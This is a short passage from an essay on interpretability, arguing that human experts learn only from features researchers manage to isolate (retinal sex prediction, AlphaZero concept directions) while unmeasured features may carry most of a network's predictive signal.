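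But in each of these cases, someone had to isolate the feature before anyone could learn it. The eye researchers had a network that could already predict sex, the correct answer for every patient, and tools that showed where to look. Schut and colleagues found a direction in AlphaZero's activity before they had a puzzle to show a grandmaster. Experts can't edit features that the search missed, and those features may carry most of the signal. Under the bell-curve model, if the remaining clues are independent of the measured ones, removing every measured difference between men's and women's eyes would lower the AUC only from 0.97 to about 0.96.
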